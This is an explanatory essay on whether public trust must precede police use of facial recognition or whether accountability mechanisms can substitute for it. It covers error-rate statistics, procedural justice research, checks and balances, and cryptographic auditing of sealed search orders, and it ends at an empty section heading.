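# Public trust in institutions and the governance of surveillance technology

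## What trust, accountability and facial recognition mean

Facial recognition is a biometric technology that estimates how alike two faces are. Police use it to identify suspects from footage, to identify people who cannot or will not give their names, and to spot people they are looking for in a passing crowd. Governments have also adopted other surveillance tools in recent years, including licence plate readers, which are cameras that record passing vehicles' plates in a searchable database that agencies often share, and newer AI systems that search video and police records.

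Many citizens distrust the institutions that use surveillance technology, and researchers and campaigners disagree about what that implies. Some argue that a police force must earn public trust before it uses the technology at all. Others argue that enforceable rules and outside inspection can replace trust, because their purpose is to control institutions that nobody should have to take at their word. A third group rejects the technology under any rules. Part of the disagreement arises because "trust" often refers to several different things, and a finding about one gets mistaken for evidence about another.

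### Trust and its neighbours

London's Metropolitan Police, or the Met, uses facial recognition more than any other British force, and it can serve to keep the terms apart.

*Trust* is a person's expectation that an institution will act competently and fairly when they cannot check it themselves. A Londoner trusts the Metropolitan Police (the Met) in this sense if she walks past a police camera van and assumes, without being able to check, that the system will delete her face data. Surveys can measure trust because it is a state of mind. The Metropolitan Police (2025) reported in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* that 74% of Londoners trust the force. *Trustworthiness* is whether the institution deserves that expectation, which can only be established by examining how it behaves. Baroness Casey reviewed the Met's internal culture in 2023 and found "institutional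 homophobia, misogyny and racism", according to a 2026 briefing by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which advises members of the UK Parliament. People may trust a force that treats some of their neighbours badly, or distrust one for years after it has reformed.

*Legitimacy* is the belief that an institution has the right to hold its power and make its decisions. A person can think the officers of the Metropolitan Police (the Met) capable and decent yet deny that they have any right to scan every face on a high street, or think the force incompetent and still regard its instructions as binding. Legitimacy also differs from legality. In April 2026 the Met won a judicial review, a court challenge to the lawfulness of a public body's conduct. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force welcomed the ruling as confirmation that its use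 of the technology is lawful. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, which brought the case with a man the cameras had misidentified, had complained that Parliament never passed a law to govern the technology. A person who believes that only Parliament can grant such a power may obey the ruling and still think the power illegitimate.

*Accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The Metropolitan Police partly explained its conduct when it answered a freedom of information request about the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, a large street festival. The force named the senior officer who had approved live facial recognition there. The requester also asked how the force had decided against using it at a big march in central London. The Met replied that its policy requires no record of a decision not to deploy, so it had nothing to release.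 An outsider therefore cannot compare the decision to scan the carnival crowd with the decision not to scan the march. Even a full answer would not give the requester the power to discipline anybody. That power lies with *oversight*, the bodies and procedures that authorise, inspect and correct the use of a power. The Met's overseers include the courts, the data protection regulator and the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates the police.

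*Acceptance*, finally, is what people say they support or tolerate. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) cites surveys for the London mayor's office in which four in five Londoners support live facial recognition, and 85% do when asked about particular uses such as finding violent criminals. Acceptance does not show that a use is justified, since a majority can support something that wrongs a minority. It also does not show trust, since a resident may want the cameras because she doubts that the police will catch anyone without them.

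### How facial recognition works

According to POST, facial recognition has three steps. Software first detects a face in an image. It then extracts the face's features and converts them into a template, a string of numbers that represents the face. Finally, it compares the template with others in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. The score measures resemblance, not the probability that two pictures show the same person.

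The police then set a threshold, a number between 0 and 1, and the system disregards any pair of faces that scores below it. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, explains the trade-off in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Raising the threshold produces fewer matches and fewer false positives, in which the system mistakes a stranger for someone on the list, but more false negatives, in which it misses someone who is on the list. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, an independent testing body, assessed the live system used by the Met and South Wales Police. It found an 89% chance that the algorithm would recognise a person on the list and, with a list of 10,000 images, at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance that it would wrongly flag someone who was not on it.

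After the software suggests a match, an officer compares the two images and decides whether they show the same person, and officers on the street decide whether to approach. This catches some errors, but an officer who starts from the software's suggestion can stick to it even when it is wrong. In February 2024 the Met's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, later a claimant in the judicial review, to a man on the watchlist. According to the South West Londoner, a local news site, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents.

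British police use the technology in three ways, which expose different people to it.

- *Retrospective facial recognition* searches an image from a past event, such as a frame of doorbell footage, against a database of known faces. The usual database in Britain holds more than 16.5 million facial records, and police in England and Wales ran 252,798 such searches in 2024. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, from which a trained operator picks out any match for investigators to check.
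- *Operator-initiated facial recognition* starts with an officer who photographs a person and checks the face against a database on the spot, through a phone app. The person knows that it is happening.
- *Live facial recognition* compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, the set of face images for which the system searches, in real time. It scans everyone who comes past, wanted or not, and for that reason it attracts most of the controversy.

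The Met draws up a fresh watchlist no more than 24 hours before each live deployment and deletes it straight afterwards, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. The system also deletes the biometric data of passers-by who match nobody. Retrospective searching has no comparable time limit, and it is open to *function creep*, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond those approved. For example, POST reports that in 2024 it emerged that police forces had run facial recognition searches on the passport database, which contains images that more than 45 million people had supplied in order to travel.

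### Ten false alerts

The British public most often asks for accuracy in police facial recognition. In research for the data protection regulator, reported in the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), 53% named accuracy among the top factors in regulating the technology, well ahead of officer training and safeguards against bias. However, the accuracy of the same system in the same year can be reported as two very different numbers.

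POST reports that the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, and that its false positive rate was 0.0003%. The force calculated that rate by dividing the ten false alerts by all the faces its cameras had scanned, more than three million between September 2024 and September 2025. As a share of alerts, the ten false ones make up 0.48%, or roughly 1 in 200, which is about 1,600 times the stated rate.

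Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. A shopper who wants to know how likely the cameras are to misidentify her on one walk through Croydon needs the share of scanned faces that trigger false alerts. An officer who has just received an alert, or the person about to be stopped, needs the share of alerts that are false. This second rate depends heavily on how many wanted people pass the cameras. Suppose the same system scanned three million people, of whom only ten were on the watchlist. At one error per 300,000 faces, it would raise about ten false alerts and, with an 89% chance of recognising each listed person, about nine true ones. More than half of all alerts would then be wrong, even though the error rate per face would still be 0.0003%.

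The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every live facial recognition deployment from January to mid-October. In Croydon on 9 January, the system scanned an estimated 7,720 faces and produced nine alerts, one of them false. The force lists the false alert rate as 0.01%, which is the share of faces scanned, but 11% of the alerts were false.

The choice of denominator mattered far more when the technology was worse. StatsChat's *Facial recognition* (2019), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, examined the same dispute over the Met's early trials. Of 42 matches, eight were correct, 30 were wrong, and the police could not find the other four people. An independent report concluded that four in five of those identified were innocent, while the police preferred an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. Big Brother Watch likewise counted 150 false matches among the Met's first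 175. The South West Londoner analysed deployment records and found that 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56% in 2025. Accuracy has therefore improved even by the measure that critics favour, and the old percentages no longer describe the system the Met uses.

The force's own publications support POST's figures, with some qualifications. Jacques confirms the 2,077 alerts, from 203 deployments, but gives the usual threshold as 0.64 rather than POST's 0.6, which is the Met's minimum. A later Met statement gives 12 false alerts "last year" instead of ten, probably because it covers the calendar year. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls an alert *true* once an operator judges that the two images show the same person, and *confirmed* only after officers have spoken to that person. In Croydon on 28 February 2026, the Met logged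 23 alerts as true, two of them unconfirmed. If the annual total follows the same practice, some of the 2,067 true alerts are based only on an operator's judgement.

A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest. The 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests, fewer than half, in part because the watchlist includes people such as registered sex offenders whom officers stop only to check that they are obeying court conditions. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. BBC News (2025), in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, reported that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few either to measure a bias precisely or to rule one out.

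Outsiders can check these rates only because the Metropolitan Police publish the raw counts, and checking turns up mistakes that no one could find from the percentages alone. The log for Uxbridge on 1 October 2026 gives one false alert among 12,308 faces as a rate of 0.00008%. The correct rate is 0.008%, a hundred times higher, though the mistake is surely clerical.

### Three readings of "precondition"

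People who call trust a precondition mean that something cannot, or should not, happen until trust exists. They differ on what that something is.

On the *empirical* reading, the public will not accept the technology without trust in those who use it. Surveys and experiments can test this claim about attitudes. It gains support if very few people who distrust the police accept the technology, and more if an experiment that lowers trust also lowers acceptance. A correlation between trust and acceptance would not be enough, because many distrustful people could still accept the technology even if trusting people were more likely to. A sizeable and lasting group who accept the technology without trusting its operator would be evidence against the claim. London's figures suggest that such a group may exist. If 80% support live facial recognition and only 74% trust the Met, then at least 6% support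 it without trusting the force, provided that both figures describe the same population.

The *functional* reading is that the bodies meant to control the technology will not work without public trust. This is plausible because overseers depend on people to bring complaints, give evidence and believe the findings, and people who expect nothing from the system may do none of these. Evidence for this reading would include complaints falling in distrustful neighbourhoods that still suffer errors, or sound rules failing wherever trust was low. But an overseer can also fail for lack of money or legal powers, so a failure in a distrustful city proves little until one has ruled out those causes. Any case in which an inspector or court forced a distrusted police force to change what it did would count against the reading. It also matters which institution people distrust. Thompson went to court because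 he had no faith in the Met's cameras, and to do that he needed some confidence in the judges but not in the police.

The *normative* reading holds that the police ought not to use facial recognition without public trust, even if the public would tolerate it and inspectors could do their work. No survey can prove or refute this, because it is a claim about what the police owe to the people they watch. But the argument is stronger if distrust follows real mistreatment, if the people who distrust the police are also the ones harmed by the technology's errors, and if they cannot avoid the cameras in daily life. It is weaker if distrust persists against a force that behaves well, or if giving up the technology would leave victims of serious crime without protection that nothing else could give them. The hardest case for this reading is a force that is widely trusted but does not deserve to be.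 Such a force would meet the condition, yet hardly anyone who defends the condition would want it to use facial recognition, which suggests that much of what matters morally is whether the police deserve trust.

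## The case that public trust must come first

The normative reading has an old British form, the doctrine of *policing by consent*. The Home Office's *Definition of policing by consent* (2012) lists nine principles, the second of which makes police power "dependent on public approval of their existence, actions and behaviour". Scanning faces on a high street is a police action, so the principle, read literally, requires public approval for a force's cameras as well as for the force itself. The doctrine also includes a practical claim, stated on the Mayor of London's website as the belief that "for policing to be effective, there must be broad public support".

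British officials often credit the principles to Sir Robert Peel, the Home Secretary who founded the Metropolitan Police in 1829. The Home Office concedes that no evidence links them to him and thinks the force's first two commissioners probably devised them. In *The 'Peelian Principles'*, Andrews finds almost nothing correct in the popular story. The principles' origin therefore gives the doctrine little authority, and it has to be judged on its merits.

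Consent in this sense comes from the public as a whole, and the Home Office adds that no individual can withdraw it. But in a survey of 4,109 UK adults reported in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019), 46% thought the public should be able to consent to facial recognition or opt out of it, as did 56% of Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents. A live system can hardly offer an opt-out, since it has to scan a face before it can identify it. Collective consent avoids that difficulty but leaves open how much approval is enough, and from whom. London has already met the condition if it is enough that 74% of Londoners trust the Met, but it may never do so if every sizeable community has to trust the force.

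### From fair treatment to acceptance

The American psychologist Tom Tyler's theory of procedural justice tries to explain how the police gain this approval. It holds that people judge an authority largely by whether it treats them fairly, and less by its results. Fair treatment means that officers listen, apply the rules evenly and show respect. *What's in it for us?* (Degli Esposti, Ball and Dibb, 2021) summarises Tyler's view that lasting satisfaction with law enforcement depends more on shared values than on what people get out of it. The paper also cites his work with Jeffrey Fagan as evidence that people cooperate more readily with officers they consider competent, honest and benevolent, even in communities where terrorists look for support.

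Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020) applied these ideas to police cameras in *Live facial recognition*, a survey of Londoners. Three of the four researchers, Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford, explained the reasoning in an essay early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

Public trust in the police begins with everyday encounters. Suppose an officer stops a young man, explains why, hears him out and lets him go. The young man comes away thinking that the police use their power properly, and he tells his friends. A force earns legitimacy through many such encounters, but bad encounters do far more damage than good ones repair. A force that wants cameras next year is therefore unlikely to make up for a decade of rough treatment with a few months of courtesy.

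Legitimacy then affects who gets to decide. Yesberg and colleagues argue that people who regard the police as legitimate accept the force's "right to determine what is appropriate and acceptable". A Londoner who thinks this way leaves the choice of tools to the police, and assumes they will not abuse it, instead of judging each new device on its merits.

This deference in turn weakens worries about privacy. Privacy was the main influence on whether Londoners accepted live facial recognition, but trust and legitimacy seemed to "allay or possibly circumvent" the concern. A woman whose worry is allayed no longer expects the police to misuse her image, while one whose worry is only circumvented still dislikes the scan but thinks the decision is not hers to make. The second kind of acceptance looks more fragile, since one scandal could bring the worry back.

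The survey shows that people who see the police as trustworthy and legitimate are more likely to accept the cameras. But because it measured attitudes only once, it cannot show that fair treatment led people to see the police as legitimate, or that seeing them as legitimate reduced concern about privacy. People who care little about privacy may find the police easier to trust.

Yesberg and colleagues also describe how, where trust is low, the police could turn to more intrusive powers, the public could react badly, and the police could respond with still more enforcement. In LSE's *Support for increased police powers depends on public trust* (2020), Bradford gave a similar warning about enforcing lockdown. This "vicious spiral" is conjecture, and when the essay appeared, most people were complying with the Covid-19 rules and the police were using their new powers sparingly.

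If trust softens concern about privacy, however, a police force has a reason to try to change how people feel instead of improving its own conduct. *‘Only in our best interest, right?’ (2021)*, a study of public perceptions of police facial recognition, for example, recommends that police be transparent and "educate the public about misinformation", which may increase support and build trust. Transparency is worth having, but a force that pursues it to gain support has little reason to publish anything that might reduce that support.

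The doctrine of consent offers a reply to this objection. The Home Office's fifth principle directs officers to seek public favour through impartial service to the law, and not "by pandering to public opinion". In *Institutional trustworthiness and national security governance*, Ball, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2019) likewise deny that their findings call for a "charm offensive". They want states to discuss openly how they divide resources between security agencies, regulate private contractors, build policy around fundamental rights and let the public contest priorities. These are changes in conduct, so they answer the objection in principle. But survey results don't show whether a force earned the public's trust or its press office manufactured it, so a government that allowed facial recognition on the basis of a trust score would reward both equally.

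### The dispute over trading privacy for security

Policymakers have often worked with a simpler picture of public opinion. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, published by the European Union's research information service, describes the common view that lost privacy is an acceptable or even necessary cost of security. On this model, a person accepts a technology when its security benefit, *S*, exceeds its privacy cost, *P*:

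*S* > *P*

The inequality has no term for who operates the technology, so a government that wants more acceptance has to show that the technology catches more criminals or intrudes less.

Ball and colleagues found a pattern that this model leaves out. They surveyed 1,202 people in six European countries about deep packet inspection, which reads the contents of internet traffic much as a postman might open letters. People who rated security agencies as competent, benevolent and honest were more willing to accept the technology. They also thought it more effective and less intrusive. (The researchers call these ratings "institutional trustworthiness", but ratings of this kind measure trust.) If *T* stands for trust in the operator, the condition becomes something like

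*S*(*T*) + *D*(*T*) > *P*(*T*)

where the perceived benefit rises with trust, the perceived cost falls with it, and *D* is the extra willingness that comes from trust directly. Two people who know the same facts about a camera can then reach opposite conclusions because they hold different views of the police.

Pavone, Ball and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond the security paradox*, object that earlier researchers built the trade-off into their questions. If a survey asks which liberties people would give up for security, respondents cannot answer that the technology fails to meet their security needs, or that they do not think privacy and security conflict. The study drew instead on twelve "citizen summits" held in nine European countries in early 2014. About 200 people attended each summit, where they watched short films and spent the day debating surveillance technologies in small groups,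 having received a briefing beforehand.

The participants disagreed about the meaning of privacy and security, the two things they were supposed to be trading. German, Austrian and Swiss participants tended to understand privacy as a right to be left alone, while Spanish and Hungarian participants thought more about control over their data. Security meant personal safety to some and national security to others. Most participants (59%) wanted routine use of surveillance technologies for national security, yet 67% feared for their privacy and 69% wanted governments to prioritize alternatives without surveillance.

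Degli Esposti and colleagues used the summit data to examine which aspects of trust mattered for smart CCTV, phone tracking and deep packet inspection. Smart CCTV can pick out listed people, so it is the closest of the three to live facial recognition. *Benevolence*, the belief that an agency acts in the community's interest, went with greater support for all three technologies, among both critics and supporters. *Competence* mattered to both groups for phone tracking and deep packet inspection, but only to supporters for smart CCTV. *Integrity*, the belief that the agency has sound values and will not abuse its power, mattered only among critics of the two more intrusive tools. A police chief who cites arrest figures may therefore fail to reassure critics of smart cameras if they doubt that the police act in the community's interest.

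Degli Esposti, Pavone and Santiago-Gómez (2017), in *Aligning security and privacy*, report that 35% of participants found the intrusiveness of deep packet inspection acceptable given its benefits, compared with 48% for smart CCTV. More people considered smart CCTV useful and fewer considered it intrusive, so this is roughly what one would expect if people weighed intrusiveness against benefits. Dibb, Ball and Degli-Esposti (2025) therefore go too far when they conclude from the same project, in *Developing the Citizen Summit Method*, that citizens made no trade-off at all. The findings fit a more modest claim, that people do weigh privacy against security but their opinion of the institution affects how they judge both. The studies agree partly because they all draw on the same events.

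### How distrust could weaken oversight

On the functional reading, distrust damages oversight as well as acceptance. The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Some evidence shows that people disbelieve assurances. At the 2014 summits, only 19% of participants agreed that laws and regulations prevent the misuse of deep packet inspection, and 24% agreed for smart CCTV. They may have been skeptical because they distrusted the agencies, or because they were well informed. Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had recently revealed that American intelligence used deep packet inspection to spy on citizens of several countries.

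New facts may not change many minds either. In a chapter of Viola and Laidler's *Trust and Transparency in an Age of Surveillance* (2022), the political scientist Fredrika Björklund reviews research that includes a study of attitudes to a British police force. People who already trusted the force kept their opinion whether they read good or bad news about its performance. If distrust is equally hard to change, a favourable inspection report on facial recognition will convince few of the people who most need convincing.

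Distrustful people may avoid consultations. This is conjecture, but it is plausible because few will give up an evening to advise a police force that they think has already decided. The summits offer weak evidence against this, since participants with little faith in legal safeguards still spent a day debating surveillance and writing recommendations. But the organisers had recruited them, and the results exclude anyone too disillusioned to come.

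The claim that distrust suppresses complaints has indirect support. Björklund cites Arshad Ali's research on Muslim students and community organisations in New York, whom the police monitored after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The monitoring led to fear, self-censorship and less trust within the community. People who censor themselves among friends will probably also hesitate to complain to an official, and Tyler and Fagan's work on cooperation supports the same conclusion. But someone who distrusts the police may still turn to an independent inspector, much as Thompson turned to the courts. If distrust does reduce complaints, an overseer who relies on them could wrongly conclude that the public is satisfied.

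Officials might disclose less because they expect a hostile reception, which would give the public more grounds for suspicion. This step is conjecture too, and secrecy has other causes. Ball and colleagues mention the argument that disclosure could endanger national security, and an agency could argue this even if the public trusted it completely.

### Björklund on trust and surveillance

The argument so far assumes that trust can survive the surveillance it permits, but Björklund doubts that it always can. A state that monitors its citizens treats them as possible wrongdoers, yet European surveys repeatedly find that people who trust public institutions are more content with surveillance. Local case studies find that surveillance damages trust. She suggests that the two kinds of research concern different relationships: surveys mostly measure trust in institutions or strangers in general,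 while the case studies cover trust between neighbours and in direct dealings with local officials. A man could tell a pollster that he trusts the police and still feel betrayed when a camera van parks outside his mosque.

Björklund then compares two theories of where trust comes from. The institutionalist theory is that people trust institutions that perform well. This is close to procedural justice theory, and it implies that a distrusted police force can gain trust by behaving better. But people can judge performance only if they know about it, and agencies conceal much of their surveillance. The sociocultural theory is that people learn to trust in families, neighbourhoods and social networks, then extend that trust to institutions. Björklund finds this more convincing for surveillance. It would help to explain a finding from her research with Ola Svenonius in Poland, Estonia and Serbia,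 where people who trusted institutions were more accepting even of secret surveillance.

If she is right, a police force has less control over public trust than the doctrine of consent implies. Good conduct may take years to improve trust. Intrusive local policing may also take years to damage it, and the harm could spread from a few neighbourhoods to attitudes across the country long after the first surveys showed no problem.

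Surveillance may also replace trust. Björklund describes Polish ambulances with cameras on board, which protect patients from theft and crews from false accusations. This suits everyone, but patients and crews no longer need to trust each other, because both rely on whoever controls the recording. On this view, trust and surveillance are compatible in that people can keep trusting institutions while relying less and less on one another. Björklund presents this as a direction for research and calls for long-term studies of how cameras affect relations between residents.

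Trust that rests on habit is also easy to misplace, since the habit does not depend on whether the institution deserves it. Ball and colleagues warn that public acceptance of a technology sometimes reflects repression, inertia or ignorance. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. Defenders of the trust-first position can answer that they meant only trust earned through fair conduct. That answer meets the objection, but it requires somebody to establish whether the police deserve trust. A passer-by cannot do this without being able to inspect the watchlist or the deletion logs.

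## The case that accountability can do the work of trust

A passer-by cannot inspect a police watchlist, but someone else could inspect it for her, preferably someone the police did not choose and cannot ignore. People who put accountability first therefore think a public that distrusts the police can still govern facial recognition, as long as the rules would constrain even untrustworthy officers.

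### Institutions for people who do not trust them

David Hume advised anyone designing a constitution that "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He meant this as a rule of design and did not think it described most people. Brennan (2000) quotes the advice in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* when discussing who guards the guardians.

James Madison turned the rule into a plan of government in *The Federalist No. 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 supporting the proposed American constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but the editors of the US National Archives site Founders Online find the evidence for Madison stronger.) Madison wanted each branch of government to restrain the others. For this to work, he argued, the members of each branch should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointments and pay. They also need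 the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to do so, hence "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." An inspector of police face searches would fail Madison's test if the chief constable appointed and paid her. She would pass if she had her own budget, a legal right to the search records and a career that benefited when she uncovered abuse, even if she were no more virtuous than the officers she inspected.

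The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that citizens can seldom trust a government and should look instead to institutions that give officials reasons to behave well. On his "encapsulated interest" account, which Farrell summarises in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, trust is a considered expectation that another person's interests will lead them to behave in a trustworthy way. I trust a shopkeeper because he wants my custom next week, so my interests have become part of his. A Londoner has no such relationship with the officer in a camera van, who will never learn her name. The philosopher Lawrence Becker objects that Hardin's "trust" is only knowledge of other people and power over them. Farrell thinks this too simple, but the objection does not weaken the case for accountability, since laws can supply both knowledge and power.

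The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1998) argues that if a society builds distrust deeply enough into its institutions, people can safely trust each other in daily life. If a police computer routinely records everybody's searches, for example, a detective doesn't need to wonder whether the officer at the next desk is misusing it, and nobody is singled out for suspicion. In *On speaking softly and carrying big sticks*, Braithwaite adds that theories of the separation of powers have dealt only with public institutions, because the state seemed to be the threat. They therefore don't cover the private companies that sell facial recognition to police forces, or the shops that can run it themselves.

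The science fiction writer David Brin went further in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every street, one where only the police can see the pictures and another where any resident can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin expected the cameras to come anyway and preferred the open city, where citizens could watch the police. But residents who see an officer misuse a camera cannot discipline him, even though he can arrest them for misbehaviour he sees. Viola and Laidler warn that such imbalances of power shape what transparency does, and that transparency can become a tool of social control. Residents of Brin's open city could also follow their neighbours, which is much of what people fear from facial recognition.

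### One face search and seven safeguards

Suppose a detective wants to compare a doorbell-camera image of a man who stabbed someone with the police database of custody images. A colleague wants to search the same database for his ex-wife's new partner, and plans to give the stabbing as his reason. A good system would allow the detective's search and either block the colleague's or catch him later. Officials do abuse surveillance powers. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who spied on a love interest and forged judges' signatures for about a year to continue the eavesdropping.

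A *legal basis* sets out what the police may use the technology for. JUSTICE (2026), a British law reform charity, has proposed a statute that would forbid any use that doesn't meet its conditions. A search would have to be necessary, proportionate and aimed at serious harm. The police would also need reasonable suspicion tied to the particular use and a scientifically valid method. This would stop a force from openly using face searches against people who break local rules on behaviour in public places, but it would not stop the colleague, because a stabbing is serious harm and he is lying about the photograph.

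*Prior authorisation* makes the officer explain a search to somebody else before running it. It stops searches based on a hunch, and it may deter an officer who is unwilling to lie in writing. However, the person who approves the search usually hears only the officer's side. Stephen Smith, an American magistrate judge who handled surveillance requests, complained that hardly anyone appeals against these orders. The targets do not know about them, companies find it cheaper to cooperate, and agencies have no reason to challenge an order they asked for. Judges therefore approve requests with "literally no appellate guidance".

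Police in England and Wales ran an average of about 690 retrospective searches a day in 2024. Reviewing them all, at ten minutes each, would take some 42,000 hours, or roughly 26 full-time staff. A government could afford that, but a reviewer with ten minutes could check that a form was complete and would rarely have time to find out whether it was true. JUSTICE would match the level of oversight to the risk and reserve independent prior approval for the most dangerous uses, such as live facial recognition. It would also require such approval, as a last resort, before police could search passport, immigration or driving licence photographs.

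*Logging* preserves the evidence. If the software automatically records who searched, when, with which image and for which case, the colleague cannot later deny what he did or quietly swap the photograph for another. But the log records whatever reason he types in, true or not. It also misses any search he runs outside the system, for example through a commercial app on his own phone.

*Independent inspection* can expose the false reason. An inspector who compares the log with the file on the stabbing will find that the photograph does not belong there. She cannot compare every entry, so much depends on how many she samples. If a proportion *p* of searches are abusive and she examines *n* at random, the chance that she draws at least one abusive search is approximately

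1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one search in a thousand is abusive, she has a 95% chance of drawing at least one abusive search in a sample of 3,000. A sample that size is little more than 1% of a year's searches, so even a small inspectorate can discover that a force has a problem. But the chance that her sample includes the colleague's one search is only about 1 in 84. Random inspection is much better at finding widespread abuse than at catching a particular abuser. Weak inspection can even backfire. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, cites research in which hardened tax cheats learned from audits how much they could get away with.

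*Publication* lets people outside the system look for patterns. JUSTICE wants public registers, deployment records and figures on how well the technology performs for different demographic groups. From these, outsiders could see that one district's searches had tripled, or that errors fell mostly on one group, but they could not pick out the colleague's search, which would only be counted in the annual total.

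*Remedy* gives the person harmed a way to complain, correct the record and claim compensation. This works best when the harm is visible. Shaun Thompson could go to court because officers had stopped him in the street. The former wife's new partner does not know that anyone searched for his face, so he will never complain. A duty to notify people once an investigation has closed would help him, but only if the log contained the search and showed whose photograph the officer had used.

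*Sanction* gives officers and forces a reason to take the other safeguards seriously. Braithwaite proposes a pyramid of responses. A regulator normally starts with dialogue, even when the matter is serious, moves on to penalties if that fails, and finally takes away the offender's ability to do harm. Dialogue suits people who are willing to comply, and penalties suit those who calculate whether breaking the law is worth the risk. If managers are too incompetent to comply, neither will work, and the regulator has to remove them or withdraw their licence. A police force could thus receive a warning, then a legal notice, and finally lose access to the software. The colleague would more likely face dismissal or prosecution, but a penalty deters him only if he expects to be caught.

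The safeguards therefore compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. But inspection, publication, remedy and sanction all depend on the log. If a search is missing from the log, all four fail unless someone who knows about the search reports it.

### When checks distort the work

Onora O'Neill accepts that institutions need accountability but thinks that much of it does harm. In her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she argues that British governments had come to control professionals through targets, many of them chosen because they were easy to measure, and that officials then pursued the targets at the expense of the work. She observes that nobody thinks the proportion of crimes solved is the only evidence of good policing, since some crimes are easier to solve than others.

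Police who use facial recognition face similar temptations. Suppose an overseer judges a force by the share of its live alerts that are false. The force could improve the figure by filling its watchlist with people who live near the cameras and commit minor offences, because they would add true alerts. It could also raise the matching threshold, which would make it miss more of the dangerous people it wanted to find. Either change would improve the published figure without making the police better at their job.

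O'Neill calls her alternative "intelligent accountability". Institutions would keep some freedom to govern themselves, and would explain their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to judge the evidence. For face searches, this suggests having an inspector read case files and question officers, in addition to any counting of alerts.

O'Neill makes a more sweeping objection in a later talk, *What makes a Good Auditor?* She notes that two or three decades of growing accountability had coincided with declining public trust, and says that anyone who saw this elsewhere would assume it was the wrong remedy. The inference is weak because many other things changed in those decades, and O'Neill herself argues in the Reith Lectures that polls are poor evidence of whom people really trust. The objection also does not apply to those who offer accountability as a substitute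 for trust, since they never promised that trust would rise. By her own account, accountability both penalises untrustworthy conduct and gives non-experts evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system could penalise untrustworthy conduct well while the public remained as suspicious as ever.

### How to check a secret search

The police cannot publish a search that would warn a suspect, so secrecy is the hardest problem for this position. Frankle and colleagues tackled it for American court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies, affecting 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal the orders, keeping them from the public for a time, and then forget to unseal them. Judge Smith had proposed a public cover sheet for each order, with details such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal. Frankle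 and colleagues designed a system that would reveal less about each case than the cover sheets would, while letting the public check more.

The system uses a public ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them. When a judge signs an order, she posts a *cryptographic commitment* to it, a number that hides the order's contents but would expose any later change to them. She also posts the date when the seal expires. On that date, the public can ask her to reveal the order and can check that it is the one she signed.

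A small example shows how this works. Suppose that a judge authorises a face search for suspect 7 on a list numbered from 0 to 10. She picks a secret random number from the same range, say 4, and calculates

2^7 × 3^4 mod 23 = 18

where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. She posts 18 on the ledger. (This is a miniature version of the Pedersen commitment, which Frankle and colleagues mention as a suitable scheme.) Nobody can work back from 18 to the suspect, because every suspect on the list fits it with some secret number. Suspect 5, for example, fits with the secret number 7:

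2^5 × 3^7 mod 23 = 18

When the seal expires, the judge reveals 7 and 4, and anyone can repeat the calculation. To pretend that she had authorised a search for suspect 5, she would have to find the secret number that, combined with 5, also gives 18. That takes a minute with numbers this small, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, ordinary computers could not do it in any practical time.

The detective can now prove that she searched for the right person without naming him. The judge gives her the secret number 4. The detective picks a secret number of her own, 9, and posts a commitment to her search:

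2^7 × 3^9 mod 23 = 4

She also publishes the number 6, which is the difference between the two secret numbers (4 − 9 = −5, which is equivalent to 6 because the powers of 3 repeat every eleven steps). Anyone can then confirm that her entry matches the judge's:

4 × 3^6 mod 23 = 18

The suspect's number remains hidden. If she had searched for somebody else, she could not have found a figure that made the entries match, provided the numbers were full-sized. Frankle and colleagues use a more powerful technique for this step, the *zero-knowledge argument*, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. For example, it can show that a request matches one of the past month's orders without showing which one. Either method would have made it harder for the Brooklyn prosecutor to use forged orders, because no judge's entry would have matched them.

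The system also produces statistics without collecting the underlying records in one place. Each judge splits her figure, such as the number of orders she has issued for Google data, into twelve shares and sends one to each of twelve appeal courts. Someone with any eleven of the shares would learn nothing about her figure. The twelve courts then jointly compute the national total. In tests on simulated data, their part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges, about as many as in the federal judiciary. Judge Smith welcomed the system but, in MIT CSAIL's 2018 announcement, called it a "proof of concept" that had yet to become reality.

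### What the ledger cannot show

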